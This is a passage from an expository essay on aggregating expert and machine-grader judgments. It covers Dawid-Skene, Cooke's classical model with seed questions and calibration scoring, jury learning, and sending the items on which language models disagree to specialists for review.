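The Dawid-Skene model estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters. It assumes that each rater is equally likely to catch any kind of error, and that raters' mistakes are independent given the true answer. A practitioner who is excellent on workflow but mediocre on facts violates the first assumption. As a result, two experts who are both weak on workflow appear to confirm each other when they miss the same workflow error.

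In the invented panel, two experts and a practitioner, all with the detection rates above and a 5% false-alarm rate, check 1,000 passages. Each rater finds half of the errors, but with enough passages of this kind, Dawid-Skene's recall estimates converge to 55% for each expert and 43% for the practitioner.

| Who alone flagged the passage | Chance of an error according to Dawid-Skene | True chance |
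|---|---|---|
| One of the experts | 27% | 21% |
| The practitioner | 15% | 29% |

The practitioner's lone flags are better than the experts', because the experts seldom notice workflow errors, but the method ranks the experts' flags higher. A team that used these estimates to decide what to check would therefore look at the experts' flags first. Collecting more passages wouldn't correct the ranking, since the estimates already assume unlimited data.

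Gao and Zhou (2013) prove in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that majority voting and Dawid-Skene can both fail. Majority voting can fail when most raters are guessing and a few are perfect, because the guessers can outvote the few. With 100 raters of whom 10 are perfect, it is wrong about 16% of the time, while Dawid-Skene can identify the 10 and rely on their labels.

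Dawid-Skene can do worse than a majority vote when raters are good at different things. In one example, half of the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half are the reverse. Because most items are common, Dawid-Skene gives most of the weight to the raters who guess on the rare ones. When items greatly outnumber raters, it has at least a 30% chance of getting the equivalent of an eighth or more of the rare items wrong, while the majority vote's error rate falls towards zero as more raters are added.

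That result does not justify a majority vote in the workflow example. Gao and Zhou assume that raters outside their specialty guess, so their wrong guesses largely cancel out. But an expert who doesn't know a clinic's workflow usually sees nothing wrong and passes the answer, so two such experts will outvote the practitioner nearly every time.

One remedy is to fit the method separately to each type of problem, so that the practitioner has one estimated recall for workflow errors and another for factual errors. This requires enough flags of each type, and some raters besides the practitioner who can notice workflow errors, because the method learns from overlap between raters. A second remedy is to add items with known answers, so that the estimates don't depend on agreement alone.

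Dawid-Skene also has difficulty with scores on a scale, because it treats quality as a set of separate classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality varies continuously, the method may never become more accurate than a plain average, however much data it has.

### Weighting experts by known answers

Cooke's classical model tests every expert instead of relying on agreement among them. Before the real questions, experts answer "seed questions" whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Organizations mostly use the model to estimate uncertain quantities, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level, rather than to find errors. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question from a food poisoning study, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested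 positive for Salmonella.

An expert answers each question with three numbers. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low number, an even chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Two scores then determine the expert's weight.

The calibration score measures whether the truth falls where the expert's numbers imply it should. Over 20 seed questions, it should fall below the low number about once, between the low and middle numbers nine times, between the middle and high numbers nine times, and above the high number once. The model measures the departure from this pattern as:

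T = 2 × N × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)]

N is the number of questions, and the sum covers the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, approximated using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1, while an overconfident one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of 12.4 and scores 0.006.

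The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × informativeness, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The organizers usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.

Calibration scores dominate the weights because they vary much more than information scores. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. As a result, a few experts, and sometimes just one, can receive nearly all the weight.

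### Does weighting beat a plain average?

In 45 early studies, the classical model beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison measured performance by calibration × informativeness, the same formula that sets the model's weights. The comparison also scored the panels on the same questions used to set those weights.

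Other researchers therefore held some questions back when setting the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen removed one question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke, who invented the classical model, objects that removing one question at a time biases the test against the model, because experts who did badly on the removed question gain weight and the panel then has to predict that question.

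Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels outscored equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis. That is good evidence that weighting improves the combined score, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Anyone who cares more about avoiding false confidence than about narrow ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights.

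Other evidence doesn't depend on the model's own formula. Colson and Cooke cite Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of 75 million predictions on held-back questions, in which the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth 74% of the time. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good performance was just luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. Differences between experts were far larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some people are better at this than others.

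The same paper suggests that weighting accounts for the smaller part of the benefit. Averaging everyone's middle estimate produced 1.65 times the error of the weighted panel, and 1.46 times the error of a panel that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and the weights cut the remaining error by about 12%. These comparisons appear to use the same questions to set and test the weights, so the real gain from weighting may be smaller.

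Critics also doubt that a short test can measure calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, adds that seed questions are often related. If five are about oil prices in different countries and a war raises all five prices, one surprise can make an expert look incompetent on all five questions. In simulations with related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

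Weighting should help most when panel members differ a lot, and a test with language models supports this. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a simpler version of Cooke's idea, with separate weights for each subject. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Three strong models | Seven models of mixed quality |
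|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One weight per model | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| A weight for each model and subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting added 2 points for similar models and 4 for dissimilar ones, but using the best model alone did about as well. Giving each model a separate weight for each subject worked better than giving it a single overall weight. Separate weights for facts and workflow would help the invented panel in a similar way.

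A team that checks AI output could use the approach by asking raters how sure they are of each flag and mixing in planted errors of every type. But splitting the test by type makes a small sample even smaller. Twenty planted errors spread over three types leave about seven of each, which is enough to notice that someone never catches workflow errors but not to distinguish a recall of 60% from one of 70%. With a test that short, equal weights are safer for a fair score, and the team should weight raters unequally only when the differences between them are large.

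### Keeping each group's view separate

Both weighting methods assume that there is a right answer. When raters want different things, as the psychiatrists grading chatbots seemed to, a weighted average can produce a judgment that none of them holds. For this reason, Lin and colleagues argue for systems that represent several expert perspectives instead of enforcing one standard. Merging raters' judgments can also hide how well a machine grader performs. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when people disagree among themselves, comparing machine graders with a pooled human label often makes the graders appear to match or surpass people.

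Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for decisions such as whether an online comment is toxic, keeps the groups apart:

1. The team collects judgments along with a record of who made each one and which groups that person belongs to.
2. It trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item.
3. It decides who should sit on the jury, for example four physicians, four nurses and four patients.
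4. The system repeatedly draws people from those groups, predicts their votes, and reports the typical verdict.

Suppose the model predicts that 10% of physicians, 30% of nurses and 80% of patients would object to a chatbot's reply. A jury with four of each would cast about 4.8 of its 12 votes against the reply, so it would pass. A jury of two physicians, two nurses and eight patients would cast about 7.2 votes against it, so it would fail. Choosing any panel involves a decision like this, but here the team has to make it explicitly and can see that the groups disagree.

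The weak point of jury learning is that its jurors are predicted. A model can learn that nurses often object to a certain kind of advice, but it can't reproduce a real nurse's objection to something new. Predicting one expert's judgments is also hard. When Lin and colleagues edited a small, older language model to imitate each of the nine experts who had scored business proposals, 42% of its scores were still at least two points away from the expert's. Larger models may do better, but jury learning seems safer for questions of taste and values, where a group's past reactions are a fair guide, than for catching unfamiliar errors.

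It also gives each group a share of the vote, which is the wrong way to settle a factual question. If eight patients like a reply and one pharmacist knows that it recommends a fatal dose, the team needs to check the dose, whatever the pharmacist's share of the vote.

### Sending disputed items to experts

Experts can't read everything, so a team has to choose what to show them. One inexpensive way to choose is to check where language models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify texts from 14 political science studies. For two of the studies, on climate speeches at the United Nations and on World Bank loan conditions, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates. The specialists classified the ten texts in each study with the most agreement between models and the ten with the least.

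| Agreement within each group | Texts the models agreed on | Texts the models disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The three researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

With only two possible labels, raters choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. The specialists were therefore close to unanimous on the easy texts and not far above chance on the disputed ones. Crowdworkers agreed with each other about equally often on both, so their disagreements would not have helped much to identify the hard texts.

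With five specialists and 20 texts in each column, the percentages are imprecise, and picking the most and least disputed texts exaggerates the contrast. But the same paper found a similar pattern in a larger comparison across the 14 studies, where the models disagreed with each other roughly three times as much on texts the three researchers disagreed about as on texts they agreed about.

This suggests that a team with few experts could accept the machine graders' judgments where they agree and send the other items to people. Nakamura and colleagues recommend something similar, though they mainly want reviewers to use the disputed texts to improve the instructions. When they rewrote the instructions for a study of advice to American presidents in Cold War crises, agreement among the three researchers rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Improving the instructions may be a better use of an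 expert's time than settling one text, since clearer instructions also improve later judgments.

A single expert's verdict on a disputed item is also weak evidence, because a second expert would contradict it about 40% of the time. Important items need at least two experts, who should record their reasons before they see each other's answers. If their reasons reveal a missing fact, the team can supply it. If the experts disagree because they want different things from the answer, a third expert will break the tie without resolving the disagreement.

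A more serious problem with routing by disagreement is that models can agree and be wrong. If two graders are each wrong on 8% of items, and their errors have the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for the strongest models, both will be wrong on nearly 5% of items. Their disagreements will therefore reveal only about 40% of each grader's errors. Adding a weaker but different model would expose more errors, but it would also give people more disputes to settle.

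Errors that only practitioners catch are especially likely to be ones that all the models miss. In the political science study, everyone worked from the same written instructions, so the results provide little evidence about knowledge that isn't in the instructions. If no model has the information that a clinic never books blood tests on Fridays, they will all approve a message that offers a Friday test. A team therefore has to send practitioners a random sample of the items on which the models agree, as well as the ones on which they disagree. If practitioners keep finding workflow errors in that sample, the team should send them every item that involves workflow, whether or not the models disagree.
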